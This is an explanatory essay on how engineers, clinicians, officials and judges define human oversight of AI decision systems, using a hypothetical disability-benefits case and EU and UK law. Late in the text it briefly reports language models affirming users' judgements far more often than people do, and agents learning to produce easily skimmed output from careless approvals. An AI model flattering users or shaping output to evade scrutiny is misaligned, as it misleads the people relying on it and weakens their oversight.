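# Shared definitions of human oversight, delegation and error across professions that deploy AI

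## Why professions that share an AI system need common terms

Public agencies, hospitals and courts now make many decisions about people with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which they often buy from private companies. Several professions work with the same system: engineers build and maintain it, clinicians or caseworkers read its output, officials issue decisions, and judges review the decisions that people dispute. They all use the terms "oversight" (roughly, watching the system and being able to step in), "delegation" (handing it a task) and "error" (something going wrong). But each term's meaning varies between professions, so people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether it involved oversight, delegation or error. A common definition is one that all these professions accept and apply in the same way to the same case.

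A hypothetical benefits agency that handles 10,000 disability support claims a year illustrates how the problem arises. A vendor's AI system reads the medical evidence in each claim and recommends "grant" or "refuse". A clinician checks the medical reading, an official issues the decision, and a tribunal judge hears appeals.

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis applies. Her consultant's letter describes good weeks and very bad ones. The system's summary gives the diagnosis and medication correctly but leaves out the bad weeks, and the system recommends "refuse". The agency refuses. She appeals and wins, and a parliamentary committee later asks four people whether anyone had overseen the system. All four say yes. The vendor's engineer says the team tracks the system's accuracy every day and can withdraw a bad version. The clinician says they checked that the diagnosis and medication in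 the summary matched the letter. The official says every decision needs an official's signature before it leaves the agency. The judge, speaking only of the procedure, says any claimant can appeal and the tribunal can replace the decision.

All four are telling the truth, but the clinician assumed that the official would weigh the recommendation, and the official assumed that a recommendation approved by a clinician was medically sound. The engineer was watching averages over thousands of claims, which would not reveal one missing sentence. The judge saw the file only after the claimant had gone months without the money. Nobody compared the recommendation with the whole letter before the refusal took effect, and a committee that records "oversight at four levels" will have missed that omission.

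### The parties, and who answers to whom

Even the term "AI system" needs care. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to "AI systems". *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) paraphrases the Act's definition for non-lawyers as a machine-based system that generates outputs from input data, makes decisions with some autonomy, and infers its responses rather than following only fixed rules. The agency's system fits this definition if it learned from past claims how to read a medical letter. A program that only added up points from a table written by officials would probably not fit, although the official might see much the same screen.

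The vendor ("provider" in the Act) is the organisation that develops and supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Here, the deployer is the agency, and the clinician and the official act for it. The judge is neither vendor nor deployer, because this tribunal only reviews what the agency decided. A court that used a risk score in sentencing would be a deployer.

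People who work with an AI system are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by an AI tool. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggested rating was wrong, even among those with more experience. The paper also cites police in Durham, England, who began using a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. This is weaker evidence of automation bias, because the officers may have checked the ratings and agreed with them.

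Checking an AI system's output independently can simply mean reading it. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of UK public-sector staff, described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment. She read the summary and found that it described something completely different. If she hadn't, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan. Automation bias makes loose definitions of checking risky, because a record that "a person checked it" could be true whether the social worker read the summary or only skimmed it.

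The committee's questions are also about accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the example, the actors answer to different forums. The clinician answers to a professional regulator, the vendor to the agency under a contract, and the agency to the tribunal for its decisions and to parliament for its conduct. The tribunal can overturn the refusal but has no power over the engineer.

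The choice of words can therefore determine who is held responsible. The complaint goes to the vendor if the agency classifies the missing bad weeks as a software fault, and to the clinician's regulator if it classifies them as a clinical misreading. If each side classifies them as the other's problem, no complaint is filed anywhere.

"Accountability" also has competing definitions. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2019 guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI, which treated accountability as making sure that someone takes responsibility for a system and its outcomes throughout its life, through audits, reports of negative impacts, and redress. An agency could commission the audits and compensate claimants even if no body had the power to impose anything on the vendor. In that case, the vendor would not be accountable under Bovens's definition.

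### What a definition is for

Some of the confusion arises because the same word can have different kinds of definition. A descriptive definition describes what is the case, a normative one sets out what is good enough, and a legal one specifies what triggers a duty. The official's signature can illustrate all three.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a "human in the loop" descriptively, as a person without whose contribution the process produces no decision. An official who signs every file unread meets this definition. Whether the signature is worth anything is a normative question, and the answer depends on the official's time, knowledge and authority to say no. Baum and Laux deliberately separate the descriptive question from the normative one, and point out that someone who must click "approve" on every case can be in the loop without overseeing anything.

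Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so the reading of "solely" determines whether the claimant gets that article's protection. Legal definitions can also be narrower than ordinary speech. At a 2025 seminar reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg counted examining an output after someone contests it among the many forms of human involvement, but noted that the AI Act requires oversight to take place while the system is in use. The judge in the example was therefore right in the broad sense but would be wrong under the Act.

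Problems arise when people mistake one kind of statement for another. An official who says "I was in the loop" is describing a fact, but the committee takes it to mean that the check was adequate, and the agency's lawyer takes it to mean that the decision was not solely automated. Similarly, a Dutch public algorithm register describes Avola, a decision-support tool, as making no decisions automatically, because a caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how that arrangement could fail while the description remained accurate. A records check returns out-of-date data, and the caseworker misses it because the organisation regards legal automation as free of error. Staff of an ombudsman's office had raised out-of-date data as a possible problem.

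Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that it is often convenient to let a description of human involvement become a reassurance. Their title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to talk of a "human in the loop" that puts a system in the best light without saying what the human does. They trace part of the problem to the metaphor. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing them without expecting them to act, whereas in the control loops of robotics, an operator supervises a machine from a distance and sends back instructions that change what it does. A clinician who receives the system's summary is in the loop in the first sense, but may not be able to stop a refusal.

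Normative definitions can also be mistaken for legal ones. The EDPS defines "meaningful" and "effective" oversight for its own paper and disclaims any legal interpretation, but an agency that copied those definitions into a contract could easily appear to be quoting the law.

### Evidence that the fields use the words differently

Baum and Laux call the terminology "vexingly ambiguous". They note that in computer science, "human in the loop" covers both a worker who labels the training examples for which a learning system's predictions are least certain and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They chose not to survey the literature, so their examples show that the phrase has incompatible uses, but not how common each use is.

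Some of the differences in meaning are historical. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the person in the loop to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person's responses help to train the model. The official can have all three jobs if the vendor retrains its system on the agency's decisions. An official who signs without reading still authorises the action and helps to train the model, but fails to prevent harm.

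Recent attempts to standardize the vocabulary have not produced a common definition either. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 134 studies, noted the lack of standard terms, and adopted their own very broad definition. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* has a working definition for hospitals that is based on review. These definitions identify different people when applied to the benefits agency.

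| Source | Who is "in the loop" | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and Laux | A person without whose contribution the process produces no decision | The official, even one who signs unread; the clinician only if a claim cannot proceed without the medical check |
| *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* | A staff member who reviews the output and determines whether and how to use it | The clinician and the official, but not an official who signs unread |
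| Lazaros and colleagues | Anyone whose input has an operational effect on the system's development, deployment, supervision or governance | The clinician and the official, and also the vendor's engineers and the people who label its training data |

These definitions come from written work, and people may use the terms differently on the job. In the interview study closest to the example, Schmude and colleagues questioned 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI. The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision, into their own groups, and then discussed an algorithm that the French family benefits office used to flag possible fraud. They often put the cards about explanation in a single group, but the cards about contesting a decision ended up under headings as different as "control", "appeals procedure", "judicial remedies" and "auditing". Some experts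 who knew appeals law well had not met the word "contestability", and one preferred "redress". Another said that "the different disciplines are not talking to each other".

The sample was small and came partly through the researchers' own networks. The researchers withheld participants' occupations to protect their anonymity, so readers cannot tell which profession used which meaning. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (2024) is more specific about professions, reporting that lawyers who tried an "explainable" AI tool expected it to support its conclusions with citations and relevant facts, while computer scientists have no agreed definition of explainability.

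Defining a term in legislation does not end disagreement about it. Schnitzer and colleagues studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff, and watched 11 of them apply the AI Act's risk categories to their own projects. Those 11 often found it difficult to tell whether their project was an "AI system". The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. The guidelines exclude some systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, but do not define "limited capacity". The term "safety component" was riskier because the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define it differently, so an engineer who knows the machinery rules well can misclassify a system without noticing.

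*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) found that AI researchers and policymakers tended to define AI differently. It drew on two surveys, of 98 and 86 AI researchers, and on 40 policy documents. In the second survey, 65% of the researchers preferred a definition based on how well a system reasons or performs its task, whereas 57% of the definitions in the policy documents compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. This had practical effects. About 80% of the researchers in the first survey agreed that automated licence plate readers rely on AI, but earlier work had found government employees who did not count them as AI and so might not have applied a rule about AI to them.

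The evidence is thinner for "oversight" and related terms. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) analysed 698 discussion threads from two new Reddit communities, one for people who run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) and one about a social network for such agents. They conclude that both groups talked about human control, but the first meant permissions and limits while the second meant trust and legitimacy. This finding is suggestive at best. A single analyst decided what each computer-generated topic was about, and the pooled analysis put 79% of the second community's discussion under reliability and execution risk, which fits poorly with a focus on legitimacy. The participants were also users of a new technology with no professional training, so the difference cannot be attributed to such training.

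Nobody appears to have put one case to engineers, clinicians, officials and judges and compared what each would call oversight. Wilson and colleagues propose a similar study, which would survey people who check or override AI systems and record the language they use for their own work. Medicine has long used such surveys. Elder, Pallerla and Regan (2006), in *What do family physicians consider an error?*, collected 25 definitions of medical error from the literature and sent five short scenarios to American family physicians and to specialists in patient safety. Replies came from 284 physicians (28.5%) and 23 of the 25 specialists. Every respondent saw an error where a doctor had marked an abnormal result "normal". When an assistant dropped a blood tube and the patient had to come back, 47% of the physicians and 57% of the specialists called it an error. All five scenarios met the most used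 definition in the medical literature, yet members of a single profession divided almost evenly over the dropped tube.

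## What counts as human oversight

Definitions of human oversight differ on when the person watching an AI system must be able to step in, whether someone must have assigned them the job, and whether a person who does it badly still counts as overseeing the system. Two papers from 2026 go furthest in settling these points across disciplines. Baum and Laux start from a person's causal position in a decision, while *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, starts from how an organisation divides up work. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* came out of the 2025 seminar on oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Baum and Laux are among that paper's 20 authors, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

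### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux classify a person's role in a decision process by asking what would happen if that person contributed nothing. If the process could not then produce a decision that takes effect, the person is in the loop, and Baum and Laux compare them to a gate. If the process would still produce its decision, but the person could prevent, change or override it, they are on the loop, like a switch. A colleague who merely receives a copy of the decision is neither in the loop nor on it.

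Two rules that the benefits agency might adopt show the difference. The first requires an official to sign each refusal before it is sent. Under the second, refusals go out at five o'clock unless an official has stopped them. If the official falls ill, claims wait for a signature under the first rule, while unchecked refusals go out under the second. An influential scale of automation levels from 2000 places the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the scale presents a change in kind as one more step.

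The test's result depends on which output it is applied to. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. In the agency, the system produces its recommendation whether or not the official is present, but a refusal needs the official's signature. The official is therefore in the loop for the refusal but not for the recommendation, so anyone who says "the official is in the loop" has to name the output.

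A person on the loop who watches and lets every decision through has no causal effect on any of them. Baum and Laux still value this watching because the person would have stopped a defective decision, and they think it makes up much of effective oversight. It is hard to recognise from outside, though, because an official who never opened a file would also go a month without intervening.

Wilson and colleagues accept the loop metaphor for robot control and for systems that keep learning from people's feedback, but consider it a poor one for decision systems. In a benefits decision, information arrives from many sources, and the outcome does not routinely flow back to them. This criticism does not apply to the causal test, which does not depend on the metaphor.

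### When the person can act

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role by timing. In the synchronous form, the person can intervene before a decision takes effect. Oversight is still synchronous if the agency holds each day's refusals overnight for review. In the asynchronous form, the person reviews logs or samples after decisions take effect and can only change how the system handles later cases, for example by having the vendor retrain it.

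In the anticipatory form, the person sets limits before the system runs, such as a rule that it may never recommend refusal when a letter describes a fluctuating condition. The limits must concern a specific deployment, and the person must be able to revise them after seeing how the system behaves. Otherwise the limits are part of the system's design. Such a rule might have protected the claimant with multiple sclerosis, but its writer would never have seen her claim, and only a synchronous reviewer could have caught that particular refusal.

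*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) applies these categories to a real job. Over three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers, who include Baum, classed the tutors as asynchronous and on the loop. But the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, so the feedback led to only one change to the assistant during the study, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. The classification seems generous. Reviewers are on the loop because their reviews can change what the system does later, and for most of the term these reviews changed nothing. Faas and colleagues also regard the missing link between feedback and changes to the assistant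 as a flaw in the oversight that no interface could fix.

Other writers use the same words differently. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and handles exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. "Over the loop" combines Baum and Laux's anticipatory and asynchronous forms. The two sources disagree more deeply about approval. Baum and Laux do not consider approving each decision enough to count as oversight, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks it as the strongest form of control and recommends it for vulnerable groups, though it notes that approval decays into rubber-stamping when volumes are high.

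### Why approving every case is not enough

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene if necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They concede that there is no agreed threshold for "substantially". Under their definition, oversight is always an on-the-loop role, because an overseer can leave a case alone without stopping the process. An official who must approve every claim may also be an overseer, but having to approve claims isn't enough to qualify.

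The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a gate. But the AI Act requires effective oversight, which on Baum and Laux's account means a switch that someone is ready to use. They conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than a formal gate. A causal taxonomy cannot settle the separate question of whether a person or the system has legally taken the decision.

Part of Baum and Laux's argument depends on how they choose to define oversight. Suppose an official must sign every refusal, reads the whole letter each time and often declines to sign. Most people would call that oversight, but Baum and Laux have to describe it as one person performing two roles. The distinction is still useful because it gives the agency two things to check. The agency can tell from the workflow whether a signature is necessary, but it needs evidence about the official to know whether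 they are ready and able to intervene.

Four conditions make that readiness more concrete. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an effective overseer needs:

- causal power, meaning a real ability to change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it;
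- self-control, meaning the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the job;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

An official who sees only the system's summary lacks epistemic access, because the bad weeks appear only in the letter. An official whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may lack fitting intentions. The EDPS illustrates missing causal power with the case of Ofqual, England's exams regulator. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

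Often the only plausible overseer already works inside the process. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because the work makes that person familiar with the system but may reduce their critical distance. Their remedies include having an independent person at another level review patterns across cases or check compliance, and designing the system to reveal disagreements. The official could record a view of the letter before seeing the recommendation, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment, and a supervisor could examine the claims where that view and the recommendation differ.

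Independence also depends on how the person thinks. A judge who weighs a reoffending score against the case file and legal argument reasons alongside the tool, an arrangement Baum and Laux call complementary. They contrast this with an intensive-care clinician who, after long use of an early-warning system, has come to perceive danger much as the system represents it. That clinician can still override an alert, but the judgement behind the override comes partly from the system, and Baum and Laux call this hybrid. The two arrangements differ in degree. In the agency, a clinician who learned to assess claims from the system's summaries might not notice that a summary should have mentioned bad weeks.

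### Oversight as a division of work

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. This work is often spread across an organisation. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

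The word "deliberate" in the definition excludes chance discoveries. A clerk who happens to spot a strange refusal while filing helps the claimant, but the agency cannot count the clerk as oversight unless it has assigned and trained them for it. Monitoring here means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, legal standard or professional norm. The clinician in the example had a benchmark, the consultant's letter, but used it to check only the diagnosis and medication.

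Oversight can be effective in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person spots a bad output and overrides it. In synergy, people correct the wrong outputs and trust the right ones well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. An agency that relies on handover needs a signal that the system has reached its limits. The EDPS thinks a welfare system should alert a person when, say, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared, but warns that systems often cannot assess their own limits. The summary in the example read smoothly and triggered no alert, so only error detection could have helped.

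The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job itself, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer has its own job, which is to reduce risk, and its own staff, rules and sometimes software. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that flags possible bleeding on head scans. The radiologist who uses the flags to reach a diagnosis is in the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses is in the oversight layer, as are the safety officers who watch for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. Because the layers separate roles rather than people, a radiologist who overrides a false alarm and also reports a pattern of them is in both.

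The oversight layer usually needs dividing further:

- Real-time oversight stops, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases and leads to changes in the system, the task, the staff or the organisation.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining.

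Real-time oversight corresponds roughly to Baum and Laux's synchronous form, and systemic oversight to their asynchronous form. Compliance oversight has no counterpart in their scheme because it is distinguished by its purpose rather than its timing. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found that dividing the work could make it unclear who was responsible, much as it did between the agency's clinician and official.

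Baum and Langer co-wrote two papers that do not fully agree on whether a vendor's monitoring is oversight. In one, Sterz and colleagues treat monitoring system performance and making engineering decisions as additional duties that an overseer may have, separate from oversight. In the other, Gaube and colleagues count developers who watch for drift as part of oversight. The broader usage does little harm if the agency always writes "systemic oversight", so that nobody mistakes it for a check on individual claims.

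### Article 14 of the AI Act

The closest thing to a statutory definition is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. The vendor must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

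- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a stop.

The vendor may build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 26 as requiring the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

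These abilities are those of a switch, which fits Baum and Laux's reading. But the point about automation bias refers particularly to systems that provide recommendations for people's decisions, so the legislators evidently expected some overseers to make the decisions themselves. The Act is also concerned with whether overseers have real power. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, open for consultation until June 2026, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

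Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under the product-safety laws in Annex I. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the benefits agency were in the EU, it could run its present system unchanged until then without breaching Article 14, though the GDPR would apply throughout.

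### What supervision already means at work

The people who would apply these definitions already have their own ideas of supervision, which vary by country and employer. For a clinician, supervision usually means that a senior colleague watches a trainee closely at first and steps back as the trainee proves competent. An AI system may not reliably explain its reasoning or ask for help when unsure, as a trainee can, and its good summaries of simple letters are weak evidence that it will summarise complicated ones well. A clinician who supervises the system like a promising trainee may therefore stop checking its work closely too soon.

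A line manager in government typically allocates work, sets targets, samples files and handles complaints, but does not decide each case again. In Baum and Laux's terms, this oversight is mostly anticipatory and asynchronous. Managers must also balance consistency against discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes this as a basic tension for front-line officials, who must apply the same rules to everyone and still respond to individual circumstances. A manager who cares most about consistency might see an official's frequent overrides as poor performance, while a clinician might see them as proof that someone was reading the letters.

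An appeal judge sees only the decisions that people contest, generally after they have taken effect. The judge can replace the decision for that claimant but does not monitor the system, and someone who lacks the energy to appeal never reaches the tribunal. Appeals fit poorly into Baum and Laux's timing categories. A synchronous reviewer acts before a decision takes effect, and an asynchronous reviewer changes only later cases, but a judge changes the same decision afterwards. Their taxonomy leaves out auditing after the event, and appeals seem to fall outside it for much the same reason.

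The vendor's monitoring team works with averages and responds to a bad trend by retraining the system or returning to an earlier version. Privacy rules may prevent the team from reading the medical letters. These engineers treat a single wrong refusal as one data point, whereas the judge's whole case is about that refusal.

### Objections and replies

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on the oversight of public-sector algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and compared the oversight they call for with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people cannot reliably provide such oversight. Green infers from this that the policies give agencies a false sense of security, make flawed systems seem legitimate, and let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto front-line staff. The benefits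 agency could cite the official's signature to justify buying the system, and later to blame the official for its errors.

Green proposes replacing these rules with institutional oversight. An agency would have to make a written case that an algorithm suits the decision and supply evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

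Part of the dispute is about what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term only for judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, so the criticism does not apply to systemic or compliance oversight. Sterz and colleagues also consider the evidence more mixed. Operators have caught system errors in some settings, and accuracy on certain tasks improves when the system shortlists the options and a person chooses among them.

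A less convincing reply is that officials who rubber-stamp were never overseers, so their failures do not count against oversight. That is true under Baum and Laux's definition, but excluding every failure by definition does not answer an objection about what happens in practice. Green could ask how many officials meet the definition, and the answer might be very few. A strict definition protects claimants only if an agency that cannot find a qualified overseer stops using the system or changes the process. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight cannot be achieved, whereas Green says the agency should not use the algorithm.

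Isabella Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that both the AI Act and research on oversight focus too much on the relationship between a system and its designated human. Banks draws on sociological work by Pakarinen and Huising to argue that expertise arises from interactions between people, so the quality of oversight depends on how professionals relate to each other, to developers and to the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken these relationships, because a confident score or a fluent summary gives a professional less reason to consult a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

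The example supports Banks to some extent. A phone call between the clinician and the official would have revealed that neither had checked the whole letter, and the claimant could have described the bad weeks herself. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study also disliked their lack of contact with students and fellow tutors, and valued a new feature for sharing cases with each other. But that study concerned the experience of eight people, and Banks's essay is a theoretical argument that does not test whether closer relationships catch more errors. Treating oversight as a network of relationships also cannot replace assigning it to individuals, because a tribunal or regulator still needs to know who had the power to stop the refusal. The relational view is more useful for explaining what that person needs from others.

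Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually wears down the abilities that oversight requires. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's steps and judge whether those steps are safe. After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, and they get less practice at the underlying task. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar pattern an irony of automation, because greater automation leaves the operator less prepared for the rare cases that need intervention. If developers use approvals as training signals, careless approvals can teach the agent to produce confident, easily skimmed output, which makes further careless approval more likely.

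Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise as it works. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but doubt that these will solve the problem, because reading explanations takes the same attention that long use erodes. They also argue that nobody has demonstrated that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, and that training on the preferences of tired users could reward the wrong behaviour. Much of their evidence on agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

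The agency's system makes one recommendation per claim, so approval fatigue may be milder there than with an agent that asks permission at every step, but the loss of skill could be just as serious. Being "systematically prepared" is temporary, and a clinician who would have noticed the missing bad weeks in the system's first year might not in its third. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planted errors that test whether the overseer is still alert. Baum and Laux, like Gaube and colleagues, see more promise in limits that people set beforehand for agents that act too quickly for step-by-step approval.

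### Classifying the people in the benefits agency

A few questions, asked in order, are enough to classify anyone who works with the system:

1. Which output is at issue: the medical summary, the recommendation, the refusal or the system's future behaviour?
2. Would that output appear and take effect if this person did nothing? If not, the person is in the loop.
3. If it would, can the person prevent, change or override it? If so, do they act before it takes effect, through changes to later cases, or through limits they set in advance?
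4. Has an organisation assigned this person to watch the system, and given them the information, training, time and authority to intervene? Only then are they an overseer.
5. Do they oversee single outputs, patterns across cases, or compliance with law and contract?

The table assumes that the clinician can correct a summary before the official sees it.

| Person | Output | Position | Overseer? |
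|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Medical summary | On the loop, synchronous | In real time, but only for the diagnosis and medication |
| Official | Refusal | In the loop | No, because the agency requires a signature but has not assigned or equipped the official to check the system |
| Judge | Refusal | Neither, because the judge acts on a contested decision after it takes effect | No |
| Vendor's engineer | Future recommendations | On the loop, asynchronous | Yes, systemic, in Gaube and colleagues' sense |

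If no claim can proceed without the medical check, the clinician is also in the loop for the refusal. The engineer's position depends on having the power to withdraw a bad version, because an engineer who could only send reports to a sales department would be an observer.

In the table, nobody is responsible for comparing each recommendation with the whole letter or for enforcing the vendor's contract. The official is the obvious candidate for the first task, since they can already refuse to sign. The agency would have to assign the check explicitly, show the full letter beside the recommendation, and teach the official which conditions the system summarises badly. It would also have to give the official enough time. Ten thousand claims over 220 working days come to about 45 a day, which would leave a single official roughly ten minutes for each. Fully checking only proposed refusals would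 allow more time for each, but would leave wrongful grants unexamined.

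## When a person, and not the system, has taken the decision

Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people extra rights over important decisions made by a machine alone. Those rights no longer apply once a person has played a real enough part in the decision. A lawyer for the claimant with multiple sclerosis would therefore want to know whether the official or the system decided her claim. This is a separate question from whether anyone was overseeing the system.

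### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of disability support clearly has such effects. Solely automated decisions of this kind are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. To use health data or other sensitive data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Breaches can lead to large fines, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links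 Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators endorsed in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person signs it only as a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as the decision when a machine produces a number and a person acts on it. The case, C-634/21, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients took the decisions.

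The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that had not calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which had calculated it, would not have to give one. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody invokes the right.

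The SCHUFA ruling weakens any defence that rests on the official's signature. If officials at the benefits agency almost always follow the system's recommendation to refuse, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas the agency both uses the system and issues the refusal. If the agency must explain both the recommendation and the refusal, there is no gap in the applicant's legal protection to close, and a court could instead examine whether the official decided anything.

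The Court did not say what counts as "strongly", and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. Officials who accept 97% of recommendations may be signing without reading, or they may be reading carefully and finding that the system is usually right. To know which, the agency would need evidence of what officials did with each file.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Article 22A classes a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

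The new articles also changed the consequences of that classification. The old law banned solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from the exceptions. The new law generally allows them if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the regulator describing this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data such as health records.

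The regulator was then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what makes involvement meaningful ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The person should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
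- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

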